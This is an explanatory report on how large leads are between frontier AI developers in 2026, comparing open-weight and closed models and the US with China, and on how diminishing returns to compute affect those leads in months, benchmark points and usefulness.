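# Do leads in frontier AI shrink as a research paradigm is exhausted?

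## What counts as a lead, and when a research paradigm is exhausted

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and usually one company's best model is somewhat stronger than the rest. How long such leads last matters to investors, governments and anyone who wants a developer to slow down for safety. Some people expect a lead to shrink once the research approach behind it stops producing large gains, because the leader stalls and the others catch up. Others expect scale, secrecy and the use of AI in research to keep the leader in front. The two groups can disagree about the same numbers, partly because they mean different things by "ahead".

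The models are mostly language models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers, at first so that the model predicts text well. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, called compute, and testing and running the finished model take compute too. Better algorithms and data let the same hardware achieve more, and effective compute is compute adjusted for that improvement.

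### Who leads whom

The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. A follower is a developer, country or group of models below the frontier.

Leads between individual laboratories are short. The Decoder, a technology news site, counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Leads can also be measured between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Governments mostly care about the lead between the United States and China.

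The American lead over China is separate from the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, though people often confuse the two because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The model list of the research group Epoch AI includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, a Chinese model available only through Alibaba's service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model with downloadable weights. A strong closed model from Alibaba would shrink the American lead without changing the open-weight lag. The national lead is also defined more loosely. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* treats it largely as a matter of which country's model tops a major public leaderboard, and for how long.

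All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Developers hold some models back, and even the ones they sell may have been ready for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lag between two laboratories can therefore differ by months from the lag between their release dates.

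### Months, points and usefulness

The time lag is how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same test score. The score gap is the difference between their scores on the same date. On a chart of test scores over time, the time lag is the horizontal distance between the leader's line and the follower's, and the score gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI used this horizontal and vertical language in its 2025 comparison of open-weight and closed models.

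A slowdown can lengthen a lead in months while the score gap stays fixed. In a hypothetical example, a follower is 7 points behind the leader on some index. If the leader's score has been rising by 14 points a year, the lag is six months. If it has been rising by only 7 points a year, the lag is twelve months.

The lag does not double overnight, because it looks back along the path that the leader actually took. If progress slows today, the follower is still crossing ground that the leader covered at the old speed. Six months later the lag is nine months, and only after a full year does it reach twelve. All of that supposes that the follower slows down too, which it may not:

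| What the follower does after the leader slows from 14 to 7 points a year | Score gap one year later | Time lag one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Slows equally and stays 7 points behind | 7 points | 12 months |
| Copies every advance six months late | 3.5 points | 6 months |
| Keeps rising at 14 points a year | 0 points | 0 months |

In the middle row, the lead has halved in points but stayed the same in months. Both "the gap closed" and "the gap held steady" would be correct descriptions, but either would give the reader very little information.

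Researchers measure published lags from model release dates, not by dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress. For each date, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent day on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day. For January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, with a score gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The frontier on that index rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or roughly 13 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would equal a lag of about seven months. The two results differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps, and partly because Epoch counts a follower as level if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the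 test data. If Epoch had required a strictly higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months.

A lag also doesn't predict how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by yaroslavvb, measures the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index the tracker uses, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and these figures don't show when an open-weight model would reach that score.

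What users can do with the models is harder to chart. Cloutier and colleagues write that the open-weight Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work because the product around it is better. They also note that developers can raise public scores by training on tasks that closely resemble the tests. Small differences in reliability can also matter a lot. If a job takes fifty steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes about 36 jobs in a hundred, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes about 8. The same 3-point difference doesn't matter for a routine letter that both models write well.

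The choice of test also affects how large a lead appears. A percentage of correct answers is a bounded measure. It can't exceed 100, so the scores of leader and follower converge near the top whatever happens to the gap in their abilities. The best-known unbounded measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates each model's chance of success at each length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's original study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a follower seven months behind always has half the leader's horizon. The difference is one hour when the leader's horizon is two hours and eight hours when it is sixteen, even though the lag in months and the ratio between the horizons stay the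 same.

### Paradigms and the S-curve

The word paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, who used it for an exemplary achievement that gives a scientific community its puzzles and its standards for solving them (*Thomas Kuhn*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The economist Giovanni Dosi applied it to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). For Dosi, a paradigm includes engineers' unwritten know-how, shared ideas about how to improve things, and often a basic template that everyone modifies. *Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) uses the aeroplane as an example, with its wing loading, take-off weight, speed and range. Progress along such dimensions is a trajectory. A paradigm also determines what counts as an improvement. Engineers in the microprocessor industry expected chips to become smaller, while makers of cars and aeroplanes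 in the 1950s expected their products to grow (Carlota Perez, *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, 2009).

Perez describes the usual path as an S-shaped curve. A new technology arrives in a primitive form and improves slowly while designers and users learn. Once a dominant design takes hold, improvement is fast. Then it slows again as the technology matures. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

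y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment of fastest growth, at which performance has reached half the ceiling. Well before t₀ the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so early data say little about where the ceiling lies. Perez's example of the far end is household appliances, which began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and petered out with the electric carving knife.

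Perez plots the curve against time, while Richard Foster, who popularised it among managers in the 1980s, tied it to research effort. The difference is important for AI because if developers keep multiplying what they spend, progress per year can look steady while progress per dollar collapses. A paradigm is exhausted when further effort within it brings much smaller gains than before, so the rate of progress over time is not enough to show whether a paradigm is exhausted.

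A flat stretch may also reflect what companies chose to work on. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) argues that a technology's rate of improvement depends at least as much on strategy as on physics. It compares two electric-car start-ups that chose the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around the batteries then available and went into liquidation in 2013, while Tesla kept developing the technology and benefited as it improved. In AI, the frontier rose little for a while after GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this mostly to priorities, since OpenAI designed the next versions to be cheaper and faster.

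### The paradigms of recent AI

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper introducing a test of reasoning for AI agents, dates the dominance of pretraining scaling to 2019 through 2024. In this approach, developers train models on more text with more compute and leave the basic design alone. Reasoning models came next, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models also use extra compute to work through intermediate steps before they reply. The third approach is agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

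None of these has replaced the one before. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the major gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning, while laboratories continued to refine pretraining. The boundaries between paradigms are also a matter of judgement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats pretraining and the later stages of tuning as a single paradigm, which makes reasoning and agents phases of it. Under that broad definition, the paradigm may be far from exhausted even if text scaling alone is. A narrower definition is more useful for studying leads because it allows for one approach levelling off while another improves rapidly.

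Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn that idea into a formula. They model METR's time horizon as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base is the ability of the underlying model, reasoning is what the newer training adds, each follows its own S-curve, and the γ terms are constants fitted to the data. Because the parts multiply, a new curve can take off while an old one levels out, and the total goes on looking exponential until the last curve bends. Their fit puts the bend for reasoning in June 2026. That date is weak evidence. It rests on 15 models, with no held-out data to check it against, and the formula has no term for agents, which Cloutier and colleagues count as an era of their own. Another factor in the product would push the bend back. The mechanism is more persuasive than the date: steady progress overall is compatible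 with exhaustion in each part.

### Three kinds of exhaustion

Calling a research paradigm "exhausted" can mean that effort has diminishing returns. Doubling the compute still helps, but less than the previous doubling did. Perez calls this maturity, and a developer with enough money can keep making progress for some time despite it.

Exhaustion can also mean that an input runs short, even though the method may work as well as ever. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that developers have already used most of the high-quality data on the internet. Money and electricity can also run short, and Ge and colleagues attribute the levelling-off they see in base models to the prohibitive cost of scaling.

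Progress can also stall because new ideas stop coming. When one paradigm flattens, overall progress can continue without much harm if a successor is ready, but it levels off if there is none. *From AGI to ASI* calls predicting true paradigm shifts close to impossible, so a forecast that new ideas will dry up deserves as much suspicion as a forecast that they will keep arriving on schedule.

When further effort within a paradigm starts to bring much smaller gains, does the gap between leader and follower become smaller than it would have been had the large gains continued? Answering this requires a unit (months, points or usefulness) and a named pair of competitors. It also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, because followers copy leaders all the time, and a gap that closes during a slowdown might have closed anyway. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on competition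 in AI, distinguishes a lead that shrinks over time from one that compounds, and a leader can be far ahead in either case.

When returns to compute are falling, the leader gains fewer points from its next doubling of compute than a follower lower on the curve does, so the score gap should narrow if the follower can afford to keep adding compute. The lag in months may still grow, as in the 7-point example.

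When a resource runs short, the effect on the lead depends largely on who owns it. Nearly every developer can collect text from the internet, so when that runs out, the leader stalls and the others can catch up. But a company that has secured its own supply of chips and power can keep improving after its followers have stopped, and its lead then grows in both points and months. Records of agents at work, which *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes as new training data, probably favour companies that already have many users.

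When a paradigm stops producing new ideas, the leader has no new secrets to keep, and its old ones leak. That should help followers, unless scaling up the known methods still improves results. It is harder to predict who will lead once new ideas arrive. Cloutier and colleagues find that each AI era began with a closed laboratory jumping ahead, but that laboratory need not be the previous leader. Perez argues in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (2001) that newcomers can overcome the barriers to entry at the very start of a technology, as well as late in its life.

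## How far apart AI developers are in 2026

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on a broad index of capability. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, and longer still on tests whose questions developers can't study in advance. The leading American laboratories are much closer to each other, sometimes only days apart. A different way of measuring can double these lags.

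### Open-weight models on broad indices

Epoch AI has published two estimates based on its Capabilities Index. The first, published in October 2025, covers the period since January 2023 and gives an average lag of roughly three months and an average score gap of roughly 7 points. The calculated lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the interval for the score gap was 0 to 14 points. The second estimate covers January to May 2026 and gives a lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points, with a narrower interval for the score gap of 7 to 11 points.

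The increase in the average lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. Four months is well within the earlier interval, and the two analyses calculated the average differently. In 2025, Epoch measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score on the index and averaged across scores. In 2026, it averaged across calendar days. The lag also varied widely over time. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

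Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis whose scale stays the same over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind closed models. The United States therefore leads in closed models but is about three months behind China in open-weight ones.

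The lag depends a good deal on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it reached 93 because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. The lag grows by one day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, then drops, so a figure from release day shows it at its shortest. Epoch's 2026 method avoids this problem by averaging over every day in the period.

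### Starting a clock at each score

Developers can train towards public tests, so a comparison of 17 benchmarks separates the nine public ones from the eight whose questions are all or mostly private. The comparison uses about 110 measurements, with data up to at least April 2026.

For each benchmark, the researchers set threshold scores, usually 5 percentage points apart. Each measurement of the lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a threshold to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several thresholds on various benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 was the first open-weight model to reach several of the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those thresholds was 4.3 months.

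The method is accurate only if the benchmark's owners tested the first models able to cross each threshold. If they skipped the first open-weight model that could have reached 40 percent, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether both models were plausibly the first to cross it. They discarded measurements that a missing model would probably have changed a lot. They sometimes overruled Claude, always to include a measurement. If the same two models crossed several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted the pair once.

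Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

The researchers assign each gap to the date of the open-weight release. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are therefore assigned to January 2025, and measure the age of the capability that the best open-weight model had just matched. A forward-looking measure would assign the same gap to September 2024, as the time open-weight models took to match the newest closed capability.

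They have a good reason for this choice, because the forward-looking lag for today's best closed models is unknown until an open-weight model matches them. On Raschka's index, no open-weight model had matched Claude Fable 5.2 by 3 December, 24 days after its release, so its forward-looking lag was at least 24 days. Averaging only the models that have already been matched would make recent forward-looking lags look too short, because it would leave out the models that take longer to match. Extending a chart of past lags into the future is also risky. Dborin used such a chart in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to predict that open-weight models would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

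Part of the difference between three months and nine also comes from how the lag is calculated. Raschka dates a new open-weight model by the highest level it reaches. The clock method also counts any lower thresholds that no open-weight model had crossed before, and it tends to give larger numbers because closed models crossed those earlier. For example, one measurement for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was about ten months, though the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

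It is less clear than the two curves suggest that the lag has grown since January 2025. The tracker by yaroslavvb instead shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falling to as little as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro. R1 came out less than four weeks after V3, so the choice of starting point can reverse the trend. Raschka's release-day lags also fall, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 17-benchmark study predates both Kimi models, so the lag may have grown during 2025 and then shrunk in 2026, a pattern that the cybersecurity results fit.

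### Cybersecurity

Epoch also calculates a version of its index from cybersecurity tests alone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the top open-weight model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The closed frontier had by then reached 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

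Closed models improved sharply that spring, so any GLM-5.3 score from 158 to 165 would have given much the same lag in months. This matters because some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026, using its own cyber tests, that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Both ends of that range come from one model, GLM-5.2. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

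One of these ranges requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill to continue or been unable to sustain a long plan, and the result is consistent with either explanation. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

The cyber lag narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025, but it has since stopped narrowing. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the gap as broadly unchanged. On three new ranges with stronger defences, Kimi matched a model that represented the closed frontier in June. The lag is four months measured to Kimi's release as a service in October, or five measured to the release of its weights in November.

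Two other estimates are close to these. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes GLM-5.3 as able to build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its figure is in line with AISI's. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, based on the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. This measure has no upper limit, and Lyptus found that it had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

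### The leading laboratories

In late October 2026, three companies were within 3 points of each other on Epoch's general index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google had moved up quickly from early September, when its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's clear lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described the two as topping the index.

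That episode shows that converting points into months can mislead. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals more than four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI closed the lead in eight days at most, probably because its model was close to finished when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The gap mattered to customers, who could not yet buy OpenAI's model, but it gave little information about how far apart the two companies' research was.

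Leads of two or three points are also hard to measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October the index had them at 169 and 166, so their scores had moved by about as much as the gap between them. Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. That probability is 99 percent for GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1, but only 72 percent for GPT-6 Astra over Opus 5.5.

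A developer with a secure overall lead may still trail in a particular field. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

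### The United States and China

According to State of AI, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. Chinese models also reached the top five on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, though none took first place and held it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger lag, of about six months. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. In its full assessment, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

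The Stanford and CAISI findings can both be right. Stanford measures the gap in performance scores, while CAISI matches models by date. At the frontier's recent pace, scores rise about 7 points in six months. Many users would not notice that difference in everyday questions, but they might in a long piece of technical work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro brought China closer to the American frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index when Moonshot offered it as a service on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. For comparing countries, 23 October is a better date than 4 November, when the model's weights were released, because a Chinese model counts whether or not anyone can download it. Using the earlier date reduces the lag at release on Raschka's index from 64 days to 52.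 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the American frontier again in November.

### Why the numbers disagree

GLM-5.2's lag ranges from about three months to almost seven depending on the test, even though its release date is the same in every row below.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
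| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

Followers are not always furthest behind in cybersecurity. CAISI found a shorter lag there than overall, whereas Epoch's cyber estimate for GLM-5.3 is longer than its general one. The lag also varies across other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, where the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

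Training towards public tests probably explains much of the difference between public and private benchmarks. Developers may fail to remove test questions from their training data, or they may keep adjusting a model until its scores rise. Closed developers can do the same, but they have more paying customers whose use of the models shows what needs fixing. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers optimize more for public benchmarks, which would make its four-month estimate too low.

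The problem persists on private tests, because developers also train on the kinds of task that are easy to grade, and private benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. Epoch has tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and short research reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65 percent on average in October. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, including coding and data analysis. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate that difference in months, but the results suggest that the gap in usefulness is wider than the gap on public indices.

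Some of the lag of Chinese open-weight models on private tests may come from faulty hosting. Owners of private benchmarks don't want their questions to leak, so several run these models through outside companies that promise to keep no data. Those companies sometimes make small, hard-to-detect errors in running a model. Testers get closed models directly from their developers, so these errors lower only the open-weight models' scores.

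Private tests can also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI exposes its questions to their developers. Either could help a closed model reach a threshold early. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may therefore somewhat overstate the lag on those tests, even if the lag on real work is that long.

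Unreleased models distort every one of these comparisons. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 13 days before the public could. The research lead depends on how long each developer held its model back:

research lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

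Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working 90 days before its release, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro working 30 days before publishing the weights. The research lag would then be 124 days, not the measured 64. If Moonshot had also waited 90 days, the two lags would be equal. A delay as long as GPT-4's could make the correction larger than the measured lag.

A model that is never released to the public causes a different error because it may not appear on the chart. Epoch can't give a model a general score unless the model has enough benchmark results, and Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. If a leader keeps its best model for its own researchers, the measured frontier is too low and the score gap looks too small. The measured lag could even shrink while the leader's actual lead grows.

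## How diminishing returns change the value of more computing power

The developers with the strongest models usually have the most compute too, so the size of a lead depends partly on how much extra compute improves a model. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute improves a model less than the one before, which is a reason to expect leads to shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) turns this reasoning into a formula. In its model, the lead shrinks only when measured in some units, and only while hardware and algorithms keep improving for everyone.

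### A fixed budget against a growing one

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The scaling law is

L = A × C^(−a) + L₀

where L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues set A at 1070, a at 0.155 and L₀ at 1.7. The part of the loss above L₀, called the reducible loss, then falls by about 10 percent with each doubling of compute and 30 percent with each tenfold increase. Those percentages never change, but they apply to an ever smaller remainder.

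In the model, two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. The follower never raises its budget, but its effective compute still grows 3.92-fold a year because hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. The leader gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The spending figure is the fivefold yearly growth in compute used for the largest models from 2010 to 2022, divided by the 1.4-fold hardware improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still showed fivefold growth for frontier language models in November 2026.

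After t years, the follower's loss exceeds the leader's by

gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−a) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−a)

where C₀ is the starting compute. Both terms shrink towards zero, and the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap opens at first and later closes. It peaks at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (a × ln 3.57)

The numerator is about 0.66 and the denominator about 0.20, so the gap peaks at 3.3 years, when it is about 0.20 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). By year ten the gap has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the follower.

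The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. An older scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) has an exponent of 0.057, which moves the peak to about nine years (the paper gives about ten). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments with exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, which would put the peak at roughly five to five and a half years. Leads rise and then fall with all of these exponents, but the peak moves too much to forecast the year in which they start to shrink.

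The follower's time lag keeps growing even as the loss gap narrows. On a logarithmic scale, the follower's effective compute grows at about 52 percent of the leader's pace. After ten years, the follower has reached the level the leader reached after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind, and the lag grows by almost six months every year.

A loss gap of 0.09 may not be small. By a formula in the paper, an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of ordinary text at the peak, and about 30 in year ten, to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. Real users are much worse at this than an ideal observer, but the two models are still far from interchangeable.

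### Mixed evidence from prices and model sizes

Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in two ways. They first compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, between the best model overall and the best model that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then closed quickly.

A separate version of their model, which covers the cost of running an AI model, predicts this. They assume that a fixed budget can run an AI model nine times as large each year. Under the scaling law, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute to train, so a ninefold increase in size corresponds to an 81-fold increase in training compute, before any gain from better training algorithms. This is far above the leader's 14-fold growth, so the user on a fixed budget soon catches up completely.

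This is good evidence about what customers can buy cheaply but weaker evidence about rival developers, because the company with the best model may also sell the best cheap one. Price cuts can come from competition as well as from technology. Some convergence was also bound to happen because MMLU-Pro scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

Their other comparison held the number of parameters fixed, as a rough stand-in for training compute. The gap was then constant or widening, but they call the data inconclusive. Only open-weight developers publish parameter counts, and many small models now get far more training text than the scaling law recommends, or learn from larger models. The formula also predicts that the gap between seven-billion-parameter models will peak around 2027, so it is consistent with a gap that was still widening in 2025.

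A larger dataset gives clearer evidence that returns diminish. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025, excluding reasoning models. Among the major developers' smaller models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 1.10 in the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro. Among their larger models, the rise was 0.47. A model that starts at 50 percent would reach 75 percent with the first rise and 62 percent with the second. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the test's maximum score doesn't explain the difference. However, the comparison has only 61 models in each group, and the compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates.

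Mertens and colleagues also find that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the training compute of the top model rose almost 5,000-fold. Each doubling improved performance less than the one before, but the frontier still advanced because developers doubled compute so many times.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, examines which measures of capability behave like loss. It again considers two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other, and proves two results about any measure that rises smoothly with compute.

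On a bounded measure, the gap between two developers always shrinks to zero eventually, because both approach the same ceiling. Once the follower is near that ceiling, the leader can be only slightly ahead.

On an unbounded measure, the gap between the two sides goes to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof assumes that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually moves in only one direction.) After t years, the two sides' effective compute is 14^t and 3.92^t times the starting amount. The logarithms of these amounts grow linearly with t, so the difference between them keeps widening, but their ratio approaches 1.93. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a difference of 0.66. The gap on a measure proportional to log log C therefore approaches a nonzero constant, while the gap on any measure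 that grows more slowly goes to zero.

Very little grows as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 1.30 to 1.60 in base ten when compute (C) increases from 10^20 to 10^40 operations. Most of the unbounded measures that Fogelson and colleagues survey, including METR's time horizon and playing strength in board games, grow much faster, so the leader pulls away on those measures.

They illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so in time she will hardly notice which model she has. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate. That length has no limit, so he keeps benefiting from the larger model.

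Both engineers depend on the same error rate. If an answer takes T tokens and mistakes are rare and independent, the chance of an error is roughly the reducible loss times T. Halving the error rate then means halving the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, or roughly 90 times. At the growth rates above, the leader gets there in 1.7 years and the follower in 3.3. Suppose both start with a 10 percent chance of error in each stretch of work:

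| Years from the start | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in success rate | Leader's task length, relative to follower's | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1 times | 0 years |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.2 points | 2.7 times | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.17% | 1.0 point | 7 times | 4.8 years |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.4 points | 19 times | 7.2 years |

The task lengths assume that a model is equally reliable at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows how small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks, but it also reports that real models' accuracy varies over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. The ratios in the table are therefore illustrations.

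Even on bounded measures, convergence can take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a developer that kept to GPT-4's budget from March 2023 and improved only through shared progress, and compare its success rate with the frontier's at three task lengths. With their constants, the gap peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025 on four-minute tasks, about 34 in autumn 2026 on one-hour tasks, and about 47 around the start of 2028 on four-hour tasks. They call these curves stylised, but it is plausible that a lead could shrink on short tasks while still growing on long ones.

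Chess engines continue to improve with more compute, so the strongest still beat weaker ones, but a cheap smartphone can already defeat any human player. The best engine's lead therefore matters against other engines but not against people. A tiny advantage may also be enough when only the best model can win a prize, such as a contract awarded on a single test.

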